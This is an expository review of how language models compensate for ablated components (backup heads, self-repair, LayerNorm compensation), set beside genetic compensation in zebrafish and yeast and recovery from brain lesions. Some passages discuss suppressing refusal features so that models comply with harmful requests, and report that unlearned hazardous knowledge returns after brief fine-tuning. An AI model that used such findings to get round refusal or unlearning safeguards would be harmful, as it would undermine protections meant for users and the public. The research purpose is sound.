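Suppose a main component adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, the score the model gives that token. In backup, a second component adds nothing while the main component is present, but adds 2.5 once the main component is removed. In passive redundancy, both components are always active. For example, each could add 3, with a later component capping the total at 3.

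| | Passive redundancy | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Second component's output, main one present | 3 | 0 |
| Second component's output, main one removed | 3 | 2.5 |
| Loss from removing the main component | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss from removing the second component | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing both | 3 | 3 |
| Interaction | 3 | 2.5 |

In both cases, removing one component at a time makes the main one look unimportant and the second one irrelevant. Removing both reveals the redundancy, but the experimenter has to record the second component's output or hold it fixed to identify the type. When the experimenter removes the main component and holds the second at its output from the unedited run, the loss stays at 0 under passive redundancy but rises from 0.5 to 3 under backup.

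Duplicate genes come in both types. In 2010, Alexander DeLuna and colleagues found that 22 of 202 yeast proteins became more abundant after the duplicate of their gene was deleted.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered backup in *Interpretability in the Wild*, while tracing how GPT-2 small completes the kind of sentence that Makelov and colleagues later used. In these sentences, John gives something to an unnamed person and the model should supply "Mary". The team found 26 attention heads that are mostly responsible for the answer. Some detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from him, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. When the team replaced the name movers' outputs with averages from sentences about unrelated people, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the right name.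 They warned that removing parts of a model can change the structure the researcher is trying to map.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well this backup works. Removing the three name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backup heads at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

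The backup heads also do some work when the name movers are intact. They contributed 0.57 in the unedited model, and Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that they also copy names in more general text. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads started copying names too. Both groups may respond to the same signal that a name needs copying, which the earlier heads normally remove once they have copied the name. Biologists have a similar explanation for why duplicate genes persist. Natural selection can't easily preserve a gene whose only use is to replace another, so each copy probably has some function of its own.

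### Direct and total effects

*Interpretability in the Wild* studied a single task in a small model. In *The Hydra Effect*, a team at Google DeepMind removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The total effect of an edit is the change in the output when all later components can respond to it. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output. If Y is the output, z and z′ are the layer's original and edited values, and M stands for the other components, then

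total effect = Y(z′, M free to respond) − Y(z, M)

direct effect = Y(z′, M held fixed) − Y(z, M).

In the backup example, removing the main component has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of −0.5.

In most layers and on most prompts, the team found that removing a layer had a smaller total effect than direct effect, even though removal also deprives later layers of that layer's information. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. When they removed middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, where the relationship was strongest, the removed layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' response.

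Wang and colleagues suspected that backup came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla also shows backup and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. The DeepMind team speculated that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor a network that can work without them, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to individual attention heads and to ordinary text from the models' training data, using several families of models. They defined

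self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after an ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head had been adding 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect hardly predicted how much ablating the head would change the logit. Sometimes later components overcorrected and the model did better without the head. In other cases the logit fell by more than the head had been adding, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. Researchers therefore can't use a typical repair rate, such as 70%, to correct the result of an ablation on a particular prompt.

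### Repair without a replacement

Part of this self-repair involves no other component taking over the job. Before a model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a factor proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm in many models. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda show that if this is the only response, then

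Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE,

where S and S′ are the factors before and after the edit. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head had been adding 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale has offset more than a third of the loss.

On average, LayerNorm made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda consider this figure only a rough indication. LayerNorm's compensation also depends on the edit. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where the head mattered most, zero ablation always reduced the scaling factor, while resample ablation reduced it about 91% of the time. Experimenters can prevent this compensation by keeping the scaling factor at its original value.

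A second kind of repair comes from components that normally oppose the one removed. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula gives 0.7 of self-repair, but nothing has replaced the early component. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and trace much of it to small sets of neurons. In Llama 7B, a single neuron out of about 11,000 in the final MLP layer often made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect.

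Opposition of this kind is common in unedited models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the team changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The next layer would therefore have erased some of that output anyway, so removing it should have a smaller total effect than direct effect. But the pattern was absent from GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues found backup heads, so it can't be the general explanation for self-repair.

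Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' values in steps, from those on one statement to those on its counterpart with the opposite answer, and measured how much later parts of the model contributed at each step.

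For 68 of the 81 later directions the researchers examined, the contribution changed in proportion to the edit. A backup that switches on only in an emergency would do nothing at first and then start to respond. Of the 68, 52 contributed more to the correct verdict as the edited neurons' signal weakened. Straight lines fitted to three steps of the edit also predicted the two steps in between well. The researchers conclude that an ablation only exposes a connection that was already there.

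This is good evidence against an emergency switch on this task, at least within the neurons' natural range. It is weaker evidence that backup is an illusion, because a component that contributes more as another contributes less replaces some of the lost contribution, whether it responds gradually or suddenly. For example, Gong and colleagues found that removing more of the name movers in GPT-2 small increased the backup heads' contribution. This fits a gradual response, but the contribution was positive from the start, so the increase can't simply be the loss of an opposing effect. When Ahmad and colleagues tested their rule on GPT-2 small, it held for seven of the ten heads the edit could affect.

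Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate the different kinds of repair by preventing them one at a time. They used the same task as Wang and colleagues in Pythia models of different sizes, and disabled heads that retrieve the right name. They then held two groups of later heads at their original outputs: backup heads, and heads that normally suppress a name the model is about to predict. All the figures are in logits:

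| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with normal responses | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model did slightly better after the damage than before it. Most of its repair came from weaker suppression, since the loss was 0.08 with only the backup heads held fixed and 0.73 with the suppressing heads held fixed too. The largest model had little suppression to reduce. Its backup heads still prevented 0.30 logits of damage, even though the attention heads' direct contributions had risen by only 0.07 in total. In the two larger models, the loss with both groups held fixed was greater than the removed contribution, so the missing heads had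 evidently also been helping indirectly, and repair had hidden part of that damage.

Within this family, the same direct damage hurt the large model much more than the small one. How much this carries over to other tasks is unknown, but the result is a reason not to assume that a feature with little effect in a small model will have little effect in a larger one.

### What double ablation can find

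A backup component is hard to find in the unedited model. In the earlier example, suppose the second component outputs ReLU(2.5 − m), where m is the main component's output. When m is 3, the second component outputs 0, a small change in m leaves it at 0, and removing it changes nothing. By these measures it looks the same as a component that never does anything, but it outputs 2.5 when m falls to 0. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that no score based only on a component's activity, its sensitivity to small changes and its individual ablation effect can reliably distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

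Their method therefore measures each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% when heads were ranked by the best score from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94% figure dropped to 40%, so the result depended on which heads were missing, not just how much damage was done.

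The method was less precise elsewhere. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with more growth tended to contribute more to repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the selected heads were a better addition to a known circuit than random heads. They were also better than other heads of the same functional type, a stricter comparison, in five of the eight.

The interaction alone doesn't prove that one component backs up another. Suppose the main component adds 3 to the score and the second responds by subtracting 2.5, for a total of 0.5. Removing the main one lowers the score by 0.5, because the second then stops subtracting. Removing the second raises the score by 2.5, and removing both lowers it by 0.5. The interaction is 0.5 − 0.5 − (−2.5) = 2.5, the same as for the backup. The separate results distinguish the two cases, because removing both components lowers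 the score by 3 with a backup but by only 0.5 when the second component counteracts the main one.

A positive interaction can also come from the way the experimenter measures the behavior. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score exceeds its compliance score, and the difference is 3. Two features each contribute 2 to this difference and don't affect each other. Removing either leaves a difference of 1, so the model still refuses, but removing both leaves −1, so it complies. If the experimenter records only whether the model refuses, this looks just like synthetic lethality, even though the features' effects on the score difference add up.

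Removing two components sometimes does less damage than the sum of their separate effects. This happens when both belong to one chain, since breaking the chain a second time makes little difference. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) covers SAE features in a model trained on single-cell biological data. Removing two features from the same biological pathway had a median effect of 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and none of the 20 pairs exceeded the sum. The paper calls this redundancy because the features' effects overlap. It is nearly the opposite of the redundancy between *HMG1* and *HMG2*, where deleting either gene does little but deleting both is lethal.

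Geneticists also use double mutants to work out the order in which genes act. In the worm *C. elegans*, cells that should die survive if the gene *ced-3* is missing, and cells that should survive die if *ced-9* is missing. In worms missing both genes, the cells survive, so *ced-9* must restrain a process that needs *ced-3*. Here the double mutant resembles the mutant for the later gene, but in a chain of production steps it resembles the mutant for the earlier one, because later steps never receive any material. Geneticists therefore need to know what kind of pathway they are studying before inferring the order.

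The order of a language model's layers is already known, but the same experiment can show whether one feature acts through another. Suppose that removing feature A makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing feature B makes it comply with harmful ones. If the model complies with everything when both are removed, A normally prevents refusals that depend on B. If it still refuses harmless requests, A must also prevent refusals that don't depend on B.

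Restoring components can also reveal redundancy. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe circuits as combinations of AND gates, OR gates and ADDERs, which sum their inputs. As in Heimersheim and Nanda's logic-gate example, removing inputs one at a time can miss inputs to an OR gate, while restoring them one at a time in a run on an altered prompt can miss inputs to an AND gate. Both methods find the inputs to an ADDER, so comparing their results identifies the gate type.

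However, restoration cannot detect a fully dormant backup. The backup outputs 0 in the normal run, so copying that value into another run adds nothing. Finding the backup requires removing the main component.

### Sets of SAE features

When suppressing an SAE feature has only a small effect, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is redundancy or an incomplete edit. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small and found features that respond to particular names. Ablating one lowered the matching name's logit by about 0.7. Even with fifteen ablated at once, the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one on 98% of prompts.

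This result has simpler explanations than other features taking over. Before the edit, the right name was ahead by an average of 3.73 logits, so a loss of 0.7 would rarely change the answer. Because each feature responds mainly to one name, ablating fifteen probably removed little more from any one prompt than ablating the relevant feature alone. Together, the fifteen features explained only 31% of the variance in the model's activity at that point, compared with 99.7% for the full SAE, so much of the information about the name may never have been in the edited features. To demonstrate backup, Munigety would have had to show that some other component contributed more after the ablation.

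Joint ablation had a much larger effect in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), which studied features involved in learning a task from examples in the prompt. On one task, ablating nine features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random sets of nine similarly active features left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Across 12 combinations of task and SAE type, ablating the selected features always reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones, but the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points.

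The large drop shows that the model could not do that task well without the set, but not whether all nine features were necessary. One feature might have accounted for nearly all of the accuracy, or each might have been sufficient alone. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by ablating the whole set and restoring one feature at a time. If each feature restored the accuracy by itself, the nine would be interchangeable. If only one did, the other eight would be unnecessary on those prompts.

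*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) applies this design to an unusual transformer with several parallel residual streams. The experimenters ablated two streams at once and then restored one of them. Some pairs were unequal. For example, restoring stream 3 recovered 15.86% more of the original output than restoring stream 1. They found no case in which the model needed both streams restored to recover. The two streams in an unequal pair might look equally dispensable when ablated one at a time, so restoring them separately gives information that ablation alone would not.

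### When the suppression succeeds

Suppressing a feature may stop a behavior on some prompts but fail on others where a backup is strong enough to produce it, just as a yeast gene can be essential in one growth medium but not in another. For instance, a refusal feature could be necessary for refusing short, direct requests but not longer ones that contain more reasons to refuse.

Repair also varies between inputs because different components carry it out. For one head that Rushing and Nanda studied, the ten neurons that repaired most varied from token to token, and no neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Munigety found that rewording the prompts or using new names could greatly weaken the effect of ablating his features, even when the features still responded to the names as before. So even if a feature is active on a new prompt, suppressing it may not work there.

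The size of the drop is also hard to interpret, because it equals the feature's direct contribution, minus any repair, plus any damage caused through later components. A drop of 4 logits could come from a direct contribution of 4 with no other changes, or from a direct contribution of 3 with 1 logit repaired and 2 more lost through later components.

Holding later components at their original outputs isolates a feature's direct effect. This excludes any effect the feature has through those components, which may be most of its effect if it sits in the middle of the model. The total effect is the right measure for predicting what an edit will do in practice, but explaining the unedited model requires both measures and a record of which later components changed.

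Success may also depend on editing many places at once. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment on an 80-layer model that sometimes gave "derailed" responses. The experimenters took a direction from layer 40 and removed it at every layer, because if they had removed it at only one, later layers could have written it back. Derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other.

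Removing a direction everywhere disables both the original signal and any backup that writes along the same direction, so the result can't show how much either contributed. But it doesn't disable backups that use other directions, which may be one reason some derailed responses remained.

The direction that represents a concept can also change from layer to layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) tracked 17 concepts through 29 models. On average, a concept's directions at the start and end of the stretch of layers where it takes shape had a cosine of only 0.285. At that angle, removing the final direction would reduce the readout along the initial one by only about 8% (0.285²). An edit that uses one fixed direction at every layer may therefore miss much of the signal at some layers.

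If an edit works at all layers but not at one, recording the residual stream after the one-layer edit can help explain why. If the value along the direction stays low while the behavior continues, the model is using some other signal. If the value returns, later components have written it again. The experimenter can then repeat the one-layer edit while holding those components at their outputs from the unedited run. If the value still returns, they were already writing the same signal without the edit. If it stays low, they wrote it only in response to the edit.

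## Why can a temporary edit and a permanent deletion disagree?

A later component in a model can restore a signal that an experimenter has removed, but it does so within a single run, using weights already fixed by training. An organism born without a gene has much longer to adjust, and the adjustment can hide what the gene normally does. As a result, a knockdown lasting a few days may cause severe defects even though a permanent knockout of the same gene causes none. Off-target effects of the knockdown would produce the same disagreement, and from about 2014 zebrafish researchers argued over which explanation was right.

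### The zebrafish dispute

Morpholinos were a common way to silence a zebrafish gene before new DNA-cutting tools made it practical to disable genes permanently. Law and Sargent (2014), in *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, used one of these tools to recheck their own morpholino work on a gene called *pak4*. The mutants grew into normal, fertile adults. After ruling out several ways the fish might have kept the gene's function, such as through a duplicate copy, they concluded that the defects in their morpholino experiments had not come from silencing *pak4*. They warned that morpholino results can be misleading even when adding the gene's RNA appears to rescue the embryo.

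In *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes*, Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015) showed that *pak4* was not an isolated case. They disabled more than 20 genes, and few of the mutations harmed embryos. For ten genes, the mutants lacked defects that earlier morpholino studies had reported. The team also compared other published morpholino results with a large public collection of mutants and found that about 80% of the morpholino defects were missing in the mutants. According to the review *Genotype to Phenotype* (Salanga and Salanga, 2021), they suspected that off-target effects were more common than previously thought. They recommended using mutants as the standard for defining what a gene does, and using morpholinos only for follow-up work, after they had reproduced the mutant's defects.

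This recommendation assumes that a mutant reveals the gene's normal role. In the same year, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*. They studied *egfl7*, a gene active in blood vessels. Knocking it down had caused severe vessel defects in zebrafish, frogs and human cells, but mice without the gene looked normal. The team deleted four letters of the zebrafish gene, which introduced an early stop signal. Fewer than 5% of the mutants had bleeding in the brain, the rest had no obvious defects, and mutants grew into fertile adults.

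To find out whether the morpholino was acting on other genes, the team ran a null-background test like the one on the *pkm* flies. They injected the morpholino into the offspring of parents that each carried one mutated copy of the gene. About a quarter of such offspring inherit two mutated copies. Of 32 embryos with vessel defects, 17 had no mutated copies, 12 had one and only 3 had two, compared with about 8 expected by chance. At half the dose, only 1 of 42 embryos with defects had two mutated copies, compared with 8 of 10 normal-looking embryos. The defects therefore seemed to come from silencing the intended gene, unlike those in the flies.

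A different reagent, CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), also caused vessel defects. It blocks the copying of a gene into RNA without cutting the DNA, and it lowered *egfl7* RNA by about 60%.

The team then looked for what protected the mutants. Among more than 6,000 proteins, only Emilin3a differed significantly in abundance between mutant and normal embryos, and it was more than five times as abundant in mutants. It shares an important segment with the missing Egfl7 protein. RNA from three emilin genes also increased in mutants, but not after either kind of knockdown. Injecting emilin RNA along with the morpholino prevented circulation defects in a significant share of embryos, so extra emilin can at least partly replace the missing protein.

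Alternatively, the mutants might resist the morpholino because extra emilin strengthens blood vessels in general, which would also protect them from damage that the morpholino causes through other genes. The matching CRISPRi result makes this less likely. Still, compensation can hide off-target harm as well as the effect of losing the gene, which is a weakness of the null-background test.

### Removing the compensating gene

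*Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* (Sztal, McKaige and colleagues, 2018) went further by removing the compensation. It compared mutants and knockdowns of *actc1b*, which encodes a form of actin, a protein that muscles need to contract. Mutant fish swam only 23% less far than their normal siblings, whereas knockdown with one morpholino reduced the distance by about three quarters. RNA from a closely related gene, *actc1a*, was about 40 times as abundant in the mutants as in their normal siblings, but it did not increase significantly after the knockdown.

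The team injected morpholinos against each gene and counted the fish with severe muscle damage:

| Fish | Gene that the morpholino targets | Fish with severe damage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | *actc1b* | 39 of 41 |
| *actc1b* mutants | *actc1b* | 0 of 46 |
| Normal | *actc1a* | 0 of 28 |
| *actc1b* mutants | *actc1a* | 11 of 29 |

Normal fish can do without much of their *actc1a* product, but many mutants can't. This is better evidence of compensation than an increase in RNA alone, because hundreds of genes may change their activity in a mutant without protecting it.

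These two cases don't show that morpholinos are reliable in general. A mismatch between mutant and knockdown can have either cause, so researchers have to determine which one applies to each gene. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017), a review, lists the cancer gene *MELK* alongside *egfl7* in a table of such mismatches. For *MELK*, compensation is a poor explanation, because cancer cells also keep dividing when researchers destroy the protein directly, without mutating the gene.

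### How a broken gene can activate its relatives

Some compensation is ordinary feedback. For example, the protein RPL22 normally represses a related gene, so a mouse without RPL22 makes more of that gene's product. This feedback should follow a knockdown as well as a knockout, because both reduce the protein, so it can't explain why only the *egfl7* mutants made more emilin.

*Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019) traced the cell's response to a mutated gene back to the gene's messenger RNA, its RNA copy. If a mutation puts a stop signal too early in the messenger RNA, the cell's quality control often destroys it. This somehow leads the cell to copy related genes more often, which is called transcriptional adaptation.

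Several experiments support this account. Supplying mutants with normal RNA did not reduce the response, so the missing protein isn't the trigger. Mutations that left the faulty RNA mostly intact caused no response. Disabling *upf1*, a gene needed to destroy faulty RNA, abolished the response in three kinds of mutant. When the team injected normal embryos with RNA that cells quickly break down, the related genes became more active. RNA modified to resist breakdown had no effect. In three lines of mutant mouse cells, at least half of the genes with sequences similar to the mutated one became more active, compared with at most 21% of other genes.

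If the faulty message triggers compensation, a mutant that never makes the message shouldn't compensate. To test this, the team deleted whole genes, or the stretches of DNA that start the copying. Most of these mutants did not activate the related genes, and they had more severe defects. Fish without any of the *egfl7* gene had pronounced vessel defects and a weaker emilin response, whereas fish with the four-letter deletion looked normal. Two permanent mutations of the same gene can therefore have different effects, depending on whether they trigger compensation.

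Salanga and Salanga describe similar results from a second group, Ma and colleagues, also published in 2019. Knocking down *capn3a* gave zebrafish small livers, but mutants with an early stop signal had normal livers and more RNA from ten related genes. Knocking down *wdr5*, which helps activate those genes, made the mutants' livers small too.

Compensation can even reverse the apparent role of a gene. *Transcriptional adaptation after deletion of Cdc42 in primary T cells* concerns immune cells that kill by releasing toxic granules. Cutting the coding part of *Cdc42* activated other genes and made the cells release more granules. Cutting the region where copying of the gene into RNA begins activated none of the other genes tested and slightly reduced granule release. A researcher who had made only the first cut would have concluded that *Cdc42* restrains granule release. The second cut was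 less efficient, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

### How general is it?

*Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how destroying a faulty message makes a related gene more active. The researchers disabled genes across the whole genome of mouse cells to see which ones this response requires. One was *Ilf3*, whose protein binds RNA and moves between the nucleus and the rest of the cell. Without it, cells still destroyed the faulty message but activated the related gene much less. A 75-letter stretch of the message was enough to trigger the response. In the proposed model, such fragments guide the protein to a related gene by pairing with RNA copied from the opposite strand of that gene's DNA.

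The same team compared two ways of disrupting 84 genes in human cells: cutting, which can leave a faulty message, and CRISPRi, which stops the message from being made. Another gene's expression rose clearly more after cutting in 754 cases, as transcriptional adaptation would predict, but rose more after CRISPRi in 2,559 cases. Two ways of disabling a gene therefore often disagree, and most of the disagreement here did not fit this mechanism.

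It is still unclear whether RNA fragments alone can increase gene activity. *Real-time imaging of transcriptional feedback in nonsense-mediated mRNA decay* describes an RNA designed to cut itself, which did not increase the activity of its own gene. Other experiments with artificially destroyed RNA did find a response. The actin knockdown adds to the uncertainty, because it reduced *actc1b* RNA by more than 70% without activating *actc1a*.

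The response doesn't occur everywhere, either. Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, examined 2,863 protein-shortening mutations in 282 wild yeast strains. The yeast had less RNA from the mutated copies, as expected if cells were destroying it, but showed no clear sign of adaptation. There may have been little harm to offset because each strain also had an intact copy of the gene, but that can't be the whole explanation, since zebrafish with one intact copy do adapt, though less strongly. Timing can matter even within one species. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports adaptation in human nerve cells early in development but not later.

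Some mutants compensate in another way. In *Genetic compensation in a stable slc25a46 mutant zebrafish* (Buglo, Sarmiento and colleagues, 2020), fish that received CRISPR as embryos had damaged motor nerves, but their mutant descendants did not. The descendants no longer had the sites that the CRISPR mixture cuts, and injecting them with the same mixture did no damage, so the original defects were not off-target effects. The mutants had about as much *slc25a46* RNA as normal fish, which is evidence against RNA decay as the trigger. Most of the first generation died before adulthood, and the survivors may have carried other gene variants that helped them live without the gene. If so, selection had left only fish that could tolerate the mutation, and they had not adjusted to it.

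### Sudden and permanent damage in the brain

Temporary and permanent interventions can also give different results in neuroscience, but there the temporary one can be misleading. In 2015, Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues briefly inactivated the motor cortex of rats that had learned a precisely timed pattern of movement, which severely disrupted the movement. But when the researchers permanently destroyed the same region in other rats, the skill came back without further training.

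They found the same in zebra finches. Silencing a region called Nif badly disrupted the birds' song, but song recovered within days after Nif was destroyed. Nif sends signals to HVC, another region that controls song. Recordings showed that silencing Nif immediately disturbed activity in HVC, which recovered over the same days as the song. HVC can evidently support singing without Nif if it has time to adjust to the missing input.

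In the *egfl7* mutants, other genes masked what *egfl7* does in a normal fish. In the finches, the sudden loss of Nif temporarily disabled a region that could have worked without it, so the brief inactivation made Nif seem more important for producing song than it is. To tell these situations apart, an experimenter has to know whether function recovered because something new took it over or because a part that already performed it returned to normal.

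### A frozen model cannot adapt

After training, a language model's weights are fixed unless someone changes them. Permanently setting a neuron's outgoing weights to zero produces the same outputs as temporarily setting its activity to zero during a run. If a feature were suppressed for a million separate prompts, the effect on the last prompt would be the same as if it had come first. Self-repair within a run therefore most resembles the RPL22 kind of feedback, in which existing connections respond to a missing product, rather than a slow recovery.

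A model can adapt to losing a feature only if it is trained further. Suppose features A and B are both 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, and the refusal score is 2A + vB, with the weight v at 0. Removing A lowers the score on harmful requests from 2 to 0. B carries the same information, but the model does not use it while v is frozen at 0.

Suppose training continues with A held at zero and a penalty on harmful requests equal to the squared gap between the refusal score and 2. This penalty is (2 − v)², with slope −2(2 − v). With a step size of 0.25, v rises from 0 to 1, then to 1.5 and 1.75, and the refusal score rises with it. The model soon refuses almost as strongly as before, but through B, which played no part in its original refusals. If the training data contain only harmless requests, B is always 0, so v never changes and refusal does not return.

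Transcriptional adaptation, by contrast, starts when a cell destroys faulty messenger RNA, whether or not the cell needs the protein, and supplying normal RNA doesn't stop it. In training, a missing feature doesn't trigger any change by itself. Training changes weights only where doing so reduces the error on the training data, which makes it more like the selection that may have shaped the *slc25a46* fish.

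### What returns after retraining

In 2024, Michelle Lo, Shay Cohen and Fazl Barez removed neurons that represented particular concepts from several small language models and then retrained them. The models soon regained their performance, and the concepts reappeared in other neurons, often ones that had already responded to something similar. As in the toy example, the recovery shows that retraining could replace the original neurons, but they may still have been essential to the original model.

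Knowledge that seems to have been deleted can also return because it was still in the model. "Unlearning" methods train a model to stop displaying selected knowledge. Jakub Łucki and colleagues reported in 2024 that, for one leading method, fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge the method was supposed to have removed. Ten examples on other subjects can't have taught the model that knowledge again, so the method must mainly have blocked access to it.

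Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test for this in the same year. After applying unlearning methods to a set of facts, they retrained the models on some of those facts and asked about others that nobody could infer from the retraining material. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. They did not test on the retrained facts because the models could have newly learned those answers rather than recovered them.

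Models that never learned a subject can be hard to teach it later. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch after filtering text relevant to biological threats out of the data. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training meant to instill the missing knowledge. If a suppressed behavior returns after little training, that therefore suggests most of what it requires was still in the model.

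A model can also adapt to an edit that is in place during training. Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) fine-tuned models on data that tends to instill traits such as sycophancy, while steering them toward the trait. Once the steering stopped, these models showed less of the trait than models trained on the same data without steering. The steering had already moved the models toward fitting the data, so training built less of the trait into the weights. Lei Yu and colleagues (2024) trained chat models to refuse harmful requests while repeatedly removing the refusal direction, and the models became harder to jailbreak. A direction that controls refusal before such training may control it much less afterwards.

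### Correcting course during an answer

A frozen model can still change its response over time, because each token it writes becomes part of its input. In 2026, Alex McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B toward SAE features unrelated to the question it was answering. The model sometimes began off topic, then interrupted itself and gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. Smaller models did this less often. Setting to zero 26 features that respond to off-topic text reduced the rate of these new attempts by 25%. Prompting the model to monitor itself raised the rate about fourfold.

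No weights changed in these experiments. The off-topic sentences were new evidence in the prompt, and the model already had some ability to notice such mistakes, presumably from training. Steering will appear to have a larger effect if the experimenter scores only the first sentence rather than the final answer. To test whether the written text caused the correction, the experimenter could insert the same off-topic opening into an unsteered run. If the model corrects itself there too, the correction doesn't depend on detecting the steering.

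### What each kind of removal can show

Suppression at run time and removal followed by training answer different questions:

| Experiment | If the behavior is gone | If the behavior is present |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the feature in the frozen model | The model depended on something the edit changed | Another route was already working, or the edit was incomplete |
| Keep the feature suppressed during further training | This training did not build another route | Another route existed or training built one |
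| Remove the feature once, then train freely | This training did not restore the behavior | The feature may have returned, or another route may have replaced it |

Run-time suppression is the better experiment for studying how the existing model produces a behavior, because it leaves the weights unchanged. However, later components may fail merely because their input has suddenly become abnormal, a problem Otchy and colleagues found in brains. Retraining lets those components adjust, but it can also create a mechanism that the original model never had. Only experiments with further training provide evidence about whether a behavior will stay away, and that evidence applies only to the kind and length of training tested.

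The actin experiment suggests a way to tell a new route from an old one by removing B both before and after retraining. In the toy model, removing B has no effect on the original network but stops refusal in the retrained one, just as the morpholino against *actc1a* caused severe damage only in mutant fish. If removing B had already weakened refusal in the original model, retraining would have strengthened an existing route. The experimenter should also give an unedited copy the same extra training and then remove B from it. Without this control, the experimenter could mistake an effect of any further training for a response to the loss of A.

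## Does one feature serve one behavior?

Most examples so far have paired one feature with one behavior. But suppressing a feature to stop refusals may also change how the model reasons or writes, if the feature affects those too. And when many features contribute to a behavior, suppressing one of them may change very little. Genetics has both problems. *Beyond Mendel*, a call for new kinds of genetic experiment, calls one gene for one trait "certainly the exception rather than the rule".

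### Pleiotropy

A gene is pleiotropic if it affects several traits. The geneticist Ludwig Plate coined the term in 1910, although Gregor Mendel had noticed in 1866 that seemingly unrelated traits, such as seed color and flower patterns, can go together, as *Phenotypic screening of low molecular weight compounds* recounts. In yeast, deleting the gene *URE2* makes cells larger, shortens the ends of their chromosomes and weakens their resistance to stress.

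That example comes from *Multiple Forms of Multifunctional Proteins in Health and Disease*, which distinguishes two sources of pleiotropy. A gene's product may have several direct roles, or a single role with many consequences. Phenylketonuria is a case of the second. People with this condition lack a working enzyme for converting the amino acid phenylalanine, which causes intellectual disability, behavioral problems and physical changes. A diet low in phenylalanine from birth prevents most of the harm, so these effects share a cause.

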